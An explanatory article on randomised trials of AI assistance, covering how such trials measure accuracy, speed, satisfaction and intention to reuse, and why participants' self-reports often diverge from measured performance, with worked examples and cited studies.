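# Self-report versus measured performance in randomised trials of AI assistance

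## What a randomised trial of AI assistance records

In a randomised trial of AI assistance, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without an AI tool, then compare the results. Most of these trials study knowledge work, which produces information or judgements, such as reports, software, diagnoses or contracts. The design comes from medicine, and researchers began using it widely to test AI tools after ChatGPT was released in late 2022. In their review *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) put the productivity gain at about 20 to 60% in controlled settings and 15 to 30% in real workplaces. They warned that over 70% of the experiments used simple, well-defined tasks.

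AI safety researchers often call a trial of this kind a human uplift study. Human uplift is the change in what people can do when they have an AI system, compared with the tools they would otherwise use. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 people who run such trials, calls the term a misnomer because it suggests that the change is always an improvement. The paper notes that some trials find no improvement.

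A randomised trial of AI assistance scores people's work with and without the tool. Testing the AI by itself would cost less, but it would not show whether people do better work with it. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Agarwal and colleagues on radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than roughly three quarters of the radiologists, yet radiologists who saw its predictions took longer and were no more accurate overall than those who did not.

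Researchers can also ask participants what they thought of the tool or of their own work. Their answers are self-report, unlike scores that someone else assigns or data that a computer logs. Papers often include both self-report and scores, and the two can disagree.

### Random assignment and the treatment effect

A firm cannot tell whether an AI tool makes its staff more accurate just by comparing employees who use it with those who don't, because people who take up a new tool differ from people who leave it alone. If the adopters would score 80 out of 100 without any help and the others would score 70, the firm would see a ten-point gap and attribute it to the tool even if the tool did nothing.

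Some notation makes the problem exact. Write Y₁ for the score a person would get with the tool and Y₀ for the score the same person would get without it. The tool's effect on that person is Y₁ − Y₀. Nobody can observe this difference, since a person does a given task under one condition or the other. What the firm can observe is the gap between the average user and the average non-user, and that gap has two parts:

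observed gap = (mean Y₁ of users − mean Y₀ of users) + (mean Y₀ of users − mean Y₀ of non-users)

The first bracket is the tool's effect on the people who use it. The second is their head start, which is ten points in this example. This head start is a selection effect, a bias that arises because the people in the two groups differ.

Random assignment removes the head start. If a coin flip decides who gets the tool, neither skill nor enthusiasm can influence the choice, so the two groups have the same expected Y₀ and the second bracket averages out to zero. What remains is the treatment effect, the average difference in an outcome that assignment to the tool causes:

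treatment effect = mean outcome with AI − mean outcome without AI

The control arm supplies the second term. It consists of the participants, or in some designs the tasks, that go without the AI tool.

In any single trial, chance can still put better workers in one arm, and with few participants it often will. Larger samples and measurements from before the trial both help. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) randomised access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant inside email, meeting and document software, among 7,137 workers at 66 firms. They note that comparing the two groups' averages would have been unbiased but imprecise, because habits varied so much between workers. They therefore compared how each worker's habits had changed since before the trial.

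A treatment effect is relative to what the control arm had. Paskov and colleagues found that control arms vary widely, with some limited to internet search or ordinary software and others given human experts. One interviewee observed that programmers had autocomplete long before they had AI assistants, so even "no AI" needs a definition. Participants also know whether they are using a chatbot, unlike patients in a drug trial, who can take a placebo without knowing it. The measured effect therefore includes any effect of that knowledge on their effort and expectations.

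Being assigned a tool is also different from using it. In Dillon and colleagues' trial, some workers with a Copilot licence never used it, and some in the control arm got one anyway. Averaged across everyone in the licensed group, including those who never used Copilot, the licence cut time spent on email by 1.3 hours a week. For workers who became regular users because of the licence, meaning they used Copilot in at least half the weeks, the estimate was 3.6 hours. That estimate is the 1.3 hours divided by the share of workers who became regular users because of the licence, which implies a share of about 36%. The calculation assumes that occasional users saved no time, so 3.6 hours is too high if they saved some. The 1.3-hour figure doesn't depend on this assumption and is more useful to an employer deciding whether to hand out licences.

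### Randomising people or randomising tasks

The Copilot trial randomised people, and each worker stayed in one arm for the whole six months. Researchers can instead randomise tasks within a person, so that everyone works with the tool on some tasks and without it on others. *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (Liu and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studied only 11 teaching assistants on a machine learning course. Splitting them into two groups would have revealed very little, since one unusually diligent assistant could have swung the result. The trial randomised the students' submissions, and the assistants received an AI-drafted comment for some submissions and none for others, so a diligent assistant counted on both sides of the comparison. The drafts led assistants to give more feedback, but total time at the feedback stage went up.

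Task-level randomisation works only if the tasks are defined before they are assigned at random. Otherwise the tool can change which tasks people take on, or how they divide them up, and the two groups of tasks are no longer comparable. In a trial by the research organisation METR, 16 programmers listed and described their tasks before randomisation (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*).

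When a trial has the same person work both with and without AI, they can learn a trick from the AI on Monday and use it unaided on Tuesday, which makes the tool look less helpful than it was. Trials that assign each person to one arm have a similar problem when colleagues in different arms talk to each other, and the usual remedy is to randomise whole teams.

Self-report is also limited because a person has only one overall opinion of a tool, whereas a trial can measure their accuracy many times, both with and without it. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), staff who pull details out of clinical trial protocols worked both with AI and by hand. Scorers found the AI-assisted extractions more accurate by about half a standard deviation. Twelve of the 13 participants answered a survey at the end, and most called the AI helpful and preferable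 to manual work. Their opinions were consistent with the accuracy result, but everyone had used the tool by then, so there was no group without it to compare their answers with.

### Five kinds of record

A trial can record five different things, and a small invented trial shows how widely they can differ. An insurance firm has 40 assessors who check whether contracts contain a certain penalty clause. The firm gives 20 of them, chosen at random, an AI tool that proposes an answer and quotes the relevant passage. All 40 assessors check the same 20 contracts, for which lawyers have already settled the correct answers (the ground truth). Afterwards the firm surveys the assessors, and three months later it looks at the software logs.

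| Record | Question it answers | AI arm | Control arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured performance | How well, or how fast, did people work? | 14 of 20 correct on average | 14 of 20 correct on average |
| Perceived performance | How well, or how fast, do people think they worked? | Average guess: 17 correct | Average guess: 15 correct |
| Satisfaction | Did people like using the tool? | 18 of 20 people liked it | None |
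| Intention to reuse | Do people say they would use it again? | 17 of 20 people would | None |
| Observed later use | Do people in fact go on using it? | 11 of 20 people use it weekly | None |

The treatment effect on accuracy is 14 − 14 = 0, although nine in ten users liked the tool. Assessors in the control arm got tired and overlooked clauses in six contracts. Assessors with the tool tired less and caught those clauses, but the tool misread six other contracts with unusual wording, and the assessors accepted its answers. Accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong is called over-reliance. Users who told the survey they liked the tool were truthful, because it did make the work less tedious. Their guess of 17 was honest but mistaken, as they had not seen the answer key or done the same contracts without the tool.

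Perceived performance has an entry in both columns, because people in either arm can estimate how well they did. It can therefore have its own treatment effect, which here is two contracts. Some real trials also collect it from both arms. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), 111 people played a board game with AI help and 100 played without. The assisted players finished with more discs (27.3 against 21.5, out of 64) and rated their own performance higher on a standard workload questionnaire (3.14 against 2.01). These results are from the round with the AI present. In later rounds without it, the assisted group had no reliable advantage in discs. Measured performance with a tool and measured performance after having had one are separate outcomes, and a trial report should make clear which it means.

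Satisfaction is a little more complicated than the table suggests, because some trials ask both arms whether they liked the work rather than the tool, which the control arm never had. People can be more or less satisfied than the quality of their work would suggest. In a writing experiment by Li and colleagues (2024), summarised by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, people with ChatGPT wrote faster and made fewer grammatical mistakes but were less satisfied with the experience and with the text they produced.

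Intention to reuse cannot be compared between arms, because only people who had the tool can say whether they want it again. The insurance firm could ask its control arm whether they would like to try an AI tool, but their answers would mostly reflect what they had heard about AI. "17 of 20 would use it again" is therefore a proportion, not a treatment effect. Random assignment adds almost nothing to it, since the firm could have got the same figure by giving the tool to 20 randomly chosen employees with no control arm. Readers may still give the figure too much weight if the paper has "randomised controlled trial" in its title.

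Observed later use is firmer evidence than stated intentions because it comes from logs. In the Copilot trial, over 90% of workers with a licence tried the tool at least once. The share of these workers using it each week peaked at 55% just after they got access and settled at around 37% in the final two months. But use doesn't depend only on preference. Average use ranged from 6.3% of weeks at one firm to 75% at another, and a worker's firm predicted use better than the worker's earlier habits did. Training or management may explain this, but Dillon and colleagues could not tell. They also concede that their study lacks a clear measure of productivity, so it shows who kept using Copilot and where their time went, but not whether their work improved.

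### Choosing the outcome that counts

A trial can record many things, so it needs a primary outcome, the one result chosen before the trial as the basis for its main conclusion. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) includes this among its 33 recommendations for such trials, for the usual reason that researchers who measure many things will be tempted to report the ones that came out well. Suppose a tool has no effect, and researchers test it on 12 unrelated outcomes, calling a result significant if it would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. The probability of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. At the stricter 0.5% threshold that the guidelines propose for new claims about AI, it falls to about 6%.

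The choice of primary outcome also determines whether the tool counts as having worked. The insurance firm's trial is a success if that outcome is satisfaction, but not if it is accuracy, on which the trial found no effect.

Many people base decisions on one or the other of these measures. A company that gives a tool to a pilot group and then asks them whether to keep paying for it is relying on intention to reuse. That may be reasonable if its main worry is unused licences, but if it cares whether contracts are read correctly, it needs the accuracy scores. Sellers of security software have begun to supply such scores. Microsoft's *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2025), for example, tested administrators' speed and accuracy against a control group.

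Governments and AI developers use these trials to judge whether a model is safe to release. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, seven examined whether an AI system could help someone do serious harm, and the researchers did not expect to publish three of the 16. The median study had 110 participants. A novice's opinion that the model was no help doesn't show whether the model is dangerous, because the novice may still have got further with it than they would have alone. To find out, a trial has to score what novices achieve with the model and compare the results with those of a control arm.

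## How trials score accuracy, quality and time

Scoring is easiest when each task has one correct answer, recorded before the trial begins. In the insurance example, lawyers had already settled which contracts contained the penalty clause, so anyone could mark the assessors' answers. Most work is harder to mark. A set of symptoms can fit several illnesses, and a business memo can be well written and wrong. Researchers then have to decide what counts as a good answer, and their decision affects how helpful the AI appears.

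### Setting the ground truth

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about a medical problem. Each participant read a scenario, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, and chose the level of care they thought the patient needed, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Participants also named the medical conditions they had considered relevant.

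Doctors built the answer key. Three doctors revised ten scenarios until they all agreed on the right level of care for each. Four other doctors then read the scenarios without knowing the intended answers and listed the conditions they would consider. The researchers merged the four lists, and a participant's answer counted as correct if it named at least one condition on the merged list. The lists also tested whether the scenarios were clear enough to score participants on, and the four doctors named the intended illness every time.

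Participants typed their answers freely, so the software allowed for spelling mistakes by accepting answers that differed from a listed condition by up to 20% of its characters. The researchers chose this threshold after marking 200 answers by hand. Of those answers, the software wrongly accepted two and wrongly rejected two. Errors this rare have little effect on the comparison between arms as long as they are equally common in each.

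### Rubrics and blind grading

For longer written work, researchers use a rubric, which lists the qualities to grade and the points each is worth. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to answer an email from an imaginary boss about a struggling business. About half had an AI assistant. Before the trial, the researchers published a rubric that gave up to ten points each for content and writing, with content making up two thirds of the final weight. A reply could earn six content points for diagnosing the problem and four for proposing a solution, but a solution that ignored the root cause earned none. Very short replies with no correct content also got no writing points, because a single tidy sentence could otherwise have scored well.

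Scoring content and writing separately is useful because a chatbot can make a wrong answer read well. Among participants with less education, access to the AI raised the writing score by 1.20 standard deviations and the content score by 1.17, so it improved more than their prose. A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between one person's score and the average.

Graders should not know which arm an answer came from, because someone who distrusts AI might mark its users down. Cruces and colleagues had two economics students grade a random 10% of the replies without telling them that some participants had used AI. They also told the students not to take marks off replies that seemed suspiciously good. Graders may still recognise the assistant's style, since 64% of the people who used it pasted its text whole into their reply.

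A language model, GPT-5-mini, graded all the replies. Its marks varied from run to run, so the researchers ran it ten times and took the average. The correlations between its marks and the students' were above 0.9, which sounds reassuring but doesn't rule out favouritism towards one arm. The problem is easiest to see in a formula:

measured effect = true effect + (average grading error in the AI arm − average grading error in the control arm)

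Suppose a fair grader scores four replies 4, 5, 6 and 7, and the last two came from the AI arm. A second grader, who likes AI prose, scores them 4, 5, 7 and 8. The two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.99, but the treatment effect is 2 points using the first grader's scores and 3 using the second's.

Cruces and colleagues regraded the replies with models from two other companies. Treatment effects were somewhat larger with Claude Haiku 4.5 and somewhat smaller with Gemini Flash 3.0. All three graders were language models and could share a bias towards AI prose. A fair amount of bias would not fully account for effects as large as those on the overall score (1.24 standard deviations for people with less education and 0.83 for people with more), but it might account for an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation.

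When graders only mark answers right or wrong, the usual check is how often they agree, but this figure can mislead. If two graders each mark a random 90% of answers right, they will agree on 82% by chance, on average (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so agreement of 84% would be barely better than chance. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. In this example, kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

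### Unfinished work

Some participants run out of time or hand in work that fails. Researchers can score them as zero, give them partial credit, or leave them out of the analysis. They should choose before they see the results, because the choice can change the trial's conclusion.

In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) asked programmers, nearly all of them professionals, to add features to a web application, and counted only solutions that passed a set of automated tests. Of the 449 people who signed up, 151 submitted one. This rule ensures that everyone in the comparison completed the task, but the completion times therefore describe only people who succeeded.

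Leaving out people who don't finish a task can reverse a trial's result on speed. Suppose ten programmers work without AI. Five strong ones finish in 60 minutes and five weak ones never finish. Ten similar programmers get an AI tool, and the strong ones finish in 50 minutes and the weak ones in 100. Both strong and weak programmers did better with the tool, but the average time among finishers rose from 60 minutes to 75. A trial avoids this mistake if it also reports how many people finished, which here is 5 out of 10 without AI and 10 out of 10 with it. A related problem arises if more people quit the trial in one arm than in the other.

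### Why speed needs accuracy

The time between opening a task and submitting it includes any breaks the participant takes. Borg and colleagues' system logged both moments for each programmer, but 73 of the 151 said they had not worked in one sitting. The researchers emailed the people affected and, for 67 of them, replaced the logged time with the person's own estimate to the nearest half hour. Much of the timing data in this trial is therefore self-report. Cruces and colleagues told participants to stay on one web page, but 31% of the control arm and 19% of the AI arm left it during the task. The researchers counted any time over 20 minutes as 20 minutes, so that a few very slow participants could not distort the average. Other researchers analyse the logarithm of task time for a similar reason.

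Even a perfect clock says little unless the trial also scores the work. Suppose people without AI take 10 minutes per question and get 80% right, while people with AI take 7 minutes and get 50% right. The AI users are 30% faster. But dividing time by the share of correct answers gives a different picture:

- without AI: 10 ÷ 0.8 = 12.5 minutes per correct answer
- with AI: 7 ÷ 0.5 = 14 minutes per correct answer

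At 7 minutes a question, the AI users would need to get at least 56% right (7 ÷ 12.5) to match the others.

This calculation counts a wrong answer only as wasted time. If someone has to find and fix each mistake, that time should be included too. Per question, the AI saves 3 minutes and adds 0.3 mistakes, so it loses time overall if the average mistake takes more than 10 minutes to fix. Mistakes also differ in severity. In computer security, for example, missing an attack can do far more harm than raising a false alarm.

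A tool can also look better when a trial measures accuracy as well as speed. In Cruces and colleagues' trial, participants with less education took 10.7 minutes without AI and 9.7 with it, a saving of only 9%. But the share who found the root cause of the business problem rose from 49.5% to 84.1%. The time per correct diagnosis, calculated as before by dividing the time taken by the share who were correct, fell from about 21.6 minutes to 11.6, or by almost half.

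Many coding trials report speed with little or no measure of quality. Borg and colleagues describe field experiments by Cui and colleagues with 4,867 developers at three companies. Developers using GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, completed 26% more tasks per week. The only indicator of quality was the share of builds that succeeded, which showed no difference overall but was significantly lower with Copilot at one company. Code that builds can still do the wrong thing, so the 26% may overstate the gain in useful work.

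### The person, the AI, and the person with AI

Besides comparing people with and without the AI, researchers can test the AI by itself. Bean and colleagues found that people with a good AI can do much worse than the AI alone, although it is often assumed that they will do at least as well.

A trial run between August and October 2024 randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to one of four arms. Three arms each used a chatbot running a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). Participants in the control arm used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or trusted websites such as the National Health Service's. Each arm supplied 600 answers.

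When given the full text of the scenarios, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average, while people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The models alone chose the right level of care in 56.3% of cases, compared with less than 44.2% for people using them.

Chatbot users did worse than the control arm at naming relevant conditions. The odds of naming one were 1.76 times higher in the control arm (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13), which implies a control-arm success rate of at most about 48%. Differences in choosing the level of care were not statistically significant. The paper's abstract describes chatbot users as no better than the control arm on either question, which understates how much worse they did at naming conditions.

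The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, much less often than when they were given the full text. Users often left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Users also chose poorly among the chatbots' suggestions. About 34% of the conditions that the chatbots suggested were correct, and the share in users' final answers was only slightly higher, at 39%.

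Participants who had used GPT-4o did worse than the control group at naming conditions and no better at choosing care, yet they were more willing to recommend chatbots to friends and family for medical purposes.

Neither testing the AI alone nor using simulated patients as a cheaper substitute for real people would have revealed these findings. When the researchers had a language model play the patient and consult the chatbots, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, but it did well on different scenarios than real people did.

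The models in this trial are now two years old. Newer ones would probably do better on their own, but Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether people using them would also do better. The AI's score without users is still useful, because a large gap between it and the users' score suggests that a better interface could help more than a better model.

### Activity and finished output

An AI tool can raise one measure of output a great deal and another hardly at all. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured the output of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The measures covered several stages of work, from lines written to releases, which are packaged versions ready for use. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting all three generations of AI coding tools: autocomplete, agents that work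 alongside the developer, and agents that work on their own.

| Stage of production | Output relative to no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A company that measured productivity by commits would conclude that AI had raised it by 180%, while one that counted releases would conclude 30%. Across four app marketplaces, the researchers found more new apps but no increase in total use of new apps during their first three months.

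Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop to the work that people still do, such as reviewing code and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. This number measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, extra code is useless without extra review, and 0.25 is close to that. In a simplified version of their model, with code and human effort weighted equally:

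finished output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

With both inputs at 1, output is 1. Raising code to 2.8 while human effort stays the same raises output to only 1.24, and an unlimited supply of code would raise it to 1.26.

The developers chose when to adopt AI, so this was not a randomised trial. The researchers compared each of them with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. If people tend to take up a new tool just as they start a big project, some of the increase would have happened without AI.

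Ratios can mislead as well. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026), another observational study of GitHub projects, found that bug fixes made up a larger share of commits after developers adopted AI. That does not necessarily mean the code had more bugs, because the average number of commits per project had fallen from 19.2 a month to 7.7, while the number of bug fixes had not clearly increased. A project with two bug fixes a month would see their share rise from 10% to 25% if its commits fell from 20 to 8.

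### Costs that appear later

Working code may still be hard to change later, and a trial that ends when the programmer submits the code can't measure this. Borg and colleagues therefore ran their experiment in two phases. In the first, programmers added a feature to a recipe-search application, some with AI and some without. In the second, 75 new programmers each received one of these solutions at random and extended it without AI. If AI had made the code harder to change, the programmers who received AI-assisted solutions should have taken longer than the others.

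People who inherited AI-assisted code were not measurably slower than the rest. Their median time was 136 minutes, compared with 173 for the others, but times varied so much that the difference could easily be chance. The 95% confidence interval ran from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. The two groups' code scored 8.49 and 8.44 out of 10 on an automated measure of maintainability.

These results rule out severe harm but not moderate harm. The researchers calculated that the second phase needed 128 people for an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, but it had only 75, which lowered the chance to about 57%. The first phase was also not randomised. Its AI users already liked working with AI, and they included more beginners in Java, the programming language of the task. Random assignment in the second phase made the people who inherited the code comparable, but not the people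 who wrote it. The researchers adjusted for Java skill, but they couldn't adjust for differences they hadn't measured. The finding that AI users were 30.7% faster in the first phase is therefore weaker evidence than a randomised experiment would provide.

Adding one feature is a short test of maintenance. Borg and colleagues cite a study by He and colleagues of 806 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor. Development sped up at first, but the code became more complex and automated checks flagged more problems. The study was not randomised, but it followed real projects over time, so it could detect problems that a task of a few hours would miss.

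### Performance after the tool is removed

People may do well with an AI because they have understood the problem or because they have copied the answer. To find out which, researchers can take the tool away and test them again. Cruces and colleagues did this immediately after the main task. Everyone had to explain the root cause of the business problem to their imaginary boss and answer two multiple-choice questions.

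Most of the advantage disappeared. Participants with less education had scored 1.24 standard deviations higher with the AI than without it, but their lead then fell to 0.17, about a seventh of the original gain. Among those with more education, the remaining lead was 0.07, too small to distinguish from zero. At least in this trial, using the AI did not leave people worse off than those in the control arm.

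How people used the assistant seems to have mattered. Cruces and colleagues split the participants who had asked it for help with most of the task by how long they had spent. The quick and slow groups wrote equally good replies with the AI. In the test without it, the slow group scored 0.73 standard deviations above the control-arm participants with less education, and the quick group scored 0.07 above them. Nobody was assigned to work slowly, so the slow group may simply have been more conscientious. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for education, age and work experience, but none of these measures conscientiousness.

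Cruces and colleagues cite three other experiments in which people who relied on AI later did worse without it. One was on high-school mathematics. Another, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), was a trial of coding skill by Shen and Tamkin at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Cruces and colleagues report that the harm was concentrated among people who handed the problem over to the AI, which fits the difference between the quick and slow groups in their own experiment.

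The timing and content of the later test also affect the result. Cruces and colleagues asked about the same business just minutes after participants had worked on it, so someone could do well by remembering what the assistant had written. The researchers therefore avoid calling the remaining lead "learning". To measure learning, they would have needed a new problem that called for the same skills, preferably given after a delay.

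## How trials record satisfaction, perceived performance and intention to reuse

Researchers can survey people about a tool without an answer key, grader or stopwatch. But the same people can answer two similar questions in ways that support different conclusions, so readers need to know what the researchers asked and when they asked it to interpret a survey result.

### Questions and answer scales

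Many surveys ask how strongly people agree with a statement. Others use a slider or ask for a number. Most of the examples in the table come from two papers on fake AI assistants, *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* by Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) and *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* by Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023). One comes from *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (2025), a survey of people who work in software.

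| What it records | Sample question (some shortened) | Answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | "Using the assistant is fun" | Agreement, 1 to 7 | Kosch and colleagues |
| Perceived performance | "The AI system improved my performance" | Agreement, 1 to 7 | Kloft and colleagues |
| Perceived speed | Were you slower or faster with the AI on? | Slider, 0 (slower) to 100 (faster) | Kloft and colleagues |
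| Perceived accuracy | How many of 200 answers did you get right with the AI on? And with it off? | Two numbers | Kloft and colleagues |
| Perceived time saving | How long would an eight-hour task take you with AI? | Number of hours | *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* |
| Intention to reuse | "I intend to use the assistant to adapt the task difficulty" | Agreement, 1 to 7 | Kosch and colleagues |

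Questionnaire statements about usefulness and intention to reuse often come from the technology acceptance model, a theory of why people take up new tools. Researchers can also ask people how confident they are in each answer, to check whether their confidence matches their accuracy, or how much salary they would give up to keep using AI.

Trials often include the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire NASA developed to measure workload. Its six items cover mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and performance. Only the performance item, which asks how successful people felt, records perceived performance. The total score combines this item with the other five, so it can fall even if people don't think they did better.

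The direction of the scale also varies. Kloft and colleagues scored each item from 1 to 20, with higher numbers meaning a heavier load, so a high score on the performance item meant worse perceived performance. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, the board-game study from October 2026, the performance item ran from 1 to 7, and higher numbers meant more success.

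### Being told that an AI is helping

Kosch and colleagues tested whether a fake AI has a placebo effect. In one of their experiments, people attempted 40 word puzzles without help and another 40 while believing that an AI was watching them through their webcam and adjusting the difficulty to their stress. There was no AI, and the difficulty never changed. The 75 people in the analysis expected beforehand to solve, on average, 24.4 of the 40 puzzles with the AI and 21.1 without it. They solved about 61%, or a little over 24 puzzles, in both conditions. Afterwards they still rated their performance higher with the fake AI.

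The effect was less consistent when each person had only one version. In another experiment in the same paper, with 255 people in the analysis, a fake AI that supposedly reacted to mistakes raised people's ratings of their own performance, but the webcam version did not. Neither changed how many puzzles people solved.

Kloft and colleagues tried to lower expectations by telling about half of their 64 participants that the AI had made earlier users perform worse and feel more stressed. This made almost no difference. Participants had to say which of two letters had flashed on a screen, and both groups believed they did better with the AI on. On average, they estimated 142 correct answers out of 200 with it and 130 without it. Their measured accuracy was 90.1% with the AI and 89.4% without it, a difference of about one answer in 200.

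Participants in this experiment also responded faster when they thought the AI was on (604 milliseconds against 611). Based on the researchers' statistical model, participants seem to have taken in information faster. So belief in an AI's help may change measured performance too, although this effect was tiny.

A more recent experiment found a placebo effect mainly on expectations. Von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, had 28 students click on targets with an ordinary computer mouse. They told the students that an AI was supporting the mouse in two of the three rounds, and staged a small setup error to make this believable. Expected performance rose from 3.6 to about 5.6 on a seven-point scale. But the students' ratings of workload and usability after using the mouse did not differ significantly, and their speed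 and accuracy didn't change either. With only 28 people, the experiment could have missed a small effect. In interviews, students still described the supposed AI mouse as "smoother" or "faster", and none of them suspected a trick.

The type of question may explain some of the disagreement between these experiments. In all three papers, the fake AI had no significant effect on the NASA-TLX. The ratings that changed were answers to the researchers' own questions about performance, some of which asked people to compare working with and without the AI. Asking for a comparison may suggest that there is a difference to report. Von Felten and colleagues asked for one only before the task, so their results can't settle whether it does.

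Labels might also lower ratings. In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (Klesel and Messer, 2026), an experiment with 365 people, those who chose an "eco-friendly" small language model reported lower satisfaction and quality than those who chose a large one. The researchers call this a placebo effect, but participants chose their own model, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Researchers can't easily use a dummy chatbot as a placebo, because participants would soon notice that it didn't work. Von Felten and colleagues suggest giving the control arm another working tool, or at least measuring participants' expectations beforehand. If participants with high expectations report large benefits whether or not their scores improved, expectation probably accounts for some of the reported benefit.

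### Wording and timing

*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of research on AI coding assistants, found more positive results in studies that relied on developers' perceptions, and more neutral and negative results in studies that used objective measures and statistical tests.

Positively worded statements can hide bad outcomes, according to the review. Someone who disagrees with the statement "AI makes me faster" may mean that it makes no difference or that it slows them down. If a third of developers disagree, nobody can tell how many mean that it slowed them down. A scale that runs from "much slower" through "no difference" to "much faster" avoids this problem.

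People can also give different answers to two reasonable questions about whether AI helped them. Kloft and colleagues asked participants after the task whether the AI had improved their performance, and the average answer was close to the neutral midpoint. But participants' estimates of how many answers they got right implied a gain of about 13 in 200. These estimates combine answers from before and after the task, but the estimated gain didn't clearly shrink after the task. A paper that reported the answers to only one of these questions could show either that users saw no benefit or that they saw a substantial one.

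People's opinions also change once they have tried the task. In the webcam experiment by Kosch and colleagues, ratings fell from 4.3 out of 7 before the puzzles to 3.0 afterwards, with a similar drop with and without the fake AI. Expectations are therefore a poor substitute for perceived performance, even when both are rated on the same scale.

Long delays make people's memories less reliable. *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity* compared what 495 adolescents said about their social media use with three weeks of phone logs. Reports they gave just after the logging period did not differ significantly from the logs, but their reports about the past year did. Researchers who ask trial participants how long a task took should ask on the day of the task.

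The timing of feedback also matters, because people who have seen their score will repeat it when asked how well they did. Participants in the board-game study said how well they had done before they learned whether their moves were the best available.

### Pleasing the experimenter

Participants often work out what the researchers hope to find, and some try to help. Psychologists call the clues that reveal these hopes demand characteristics. The problem is worse when the researchers built the tool. *Context-aware Code Summary Generation* (2024) cites work by Dell and colleagues that describes participants' knowledge of the experimenter's stake as a major source of bias. The paper compared code summaries generated by several systems, so the researchers could hide which system wrote each one and shuffle the order. They also asked participants to pick a summary instead of asking how far they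 agreed that one was good.

Researchers can't hide an assistant from the person using it, although they can hide the source of a finished text. They can, however, make it easier for participants to criticise the assistant. In *Asking Questions the Right Way* (2026), which tested the researchers' own AI system, participants filled in every questionnaire without the experimenter present, and the person running each session was not the participant's supervisor. The study had only four participants, and all were from the researchers' own institution, so they may well still have wanted the system to succeed.

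The paper also claims that a wish to please could not plausibly produce its behavioural counts or its blind-rated scores. This is too strong, because participants who want to please the researchers can put more effort into the tasks that use the researchers' system. They can't raise a blind grader's marks by being polite, though, so measured performance is still better protected than self-report.

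People may treat a computer somewhat as they would treat a person, and may even be polite to it. The board-game researchers therefore put their questions about the assistant on a form in a new browser tab, away from the chat window.

Payment can affect participants' answers. Kosch and colleagues paid people nine pounds an hour, so they had no financial reason to estimate their own performance carefully. They removed 75 people from the larger experiment for failing questions about the instructions. A trial could encourage people to think harder by paying a bonus for estimates close to their true score. This would not work for satisfaction, because it has no correct answer. People who hope for more paid work from the same company, and employees whose manager chose the product, may also hesitate to criticise it.

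### Why the counterfactual question is the hardest

"How long would this have taken without AI?" sounds like a simple question. But the person answering it did the task only once, with the AI. They know roughly how long that took, have to imagine the other figure, and never find out whether they were right. The saving they report depends on both:

reported saving = 1 − (time with AI ÷ imagined time without AI)

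Suppose a report takes 60 minutes with AI and would also have taken 60 minutes without it. Someone who remembers the actual time correctly but thinks the report would have taken 75 minutes without AI will report a saving of 20%, although the tool saved nothing. If they think it would have taken 50 minutes, they will report that AI made them 20% slower.

The imagined figure may also change as people get used to AI. *Unanticipated Effects of Generative AI on Expertise Pathways and Performance Perception* (2026) describes interviews with system administrators, who keep an organisation's computers running. Once they were used to working at AI speed, manual work felt slow and frustrating, and they judged themselves against the faster pace even when they worked by hand. This may lead people to overestimate how long manual work would take. The administrators also put a lot of effort into making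 the AI's output usable, which tended to go uncounted when people judged productivity. Both errors would make AI seem more helpful than it is. The study didn't time anyone, so it can't show how large these errors are.

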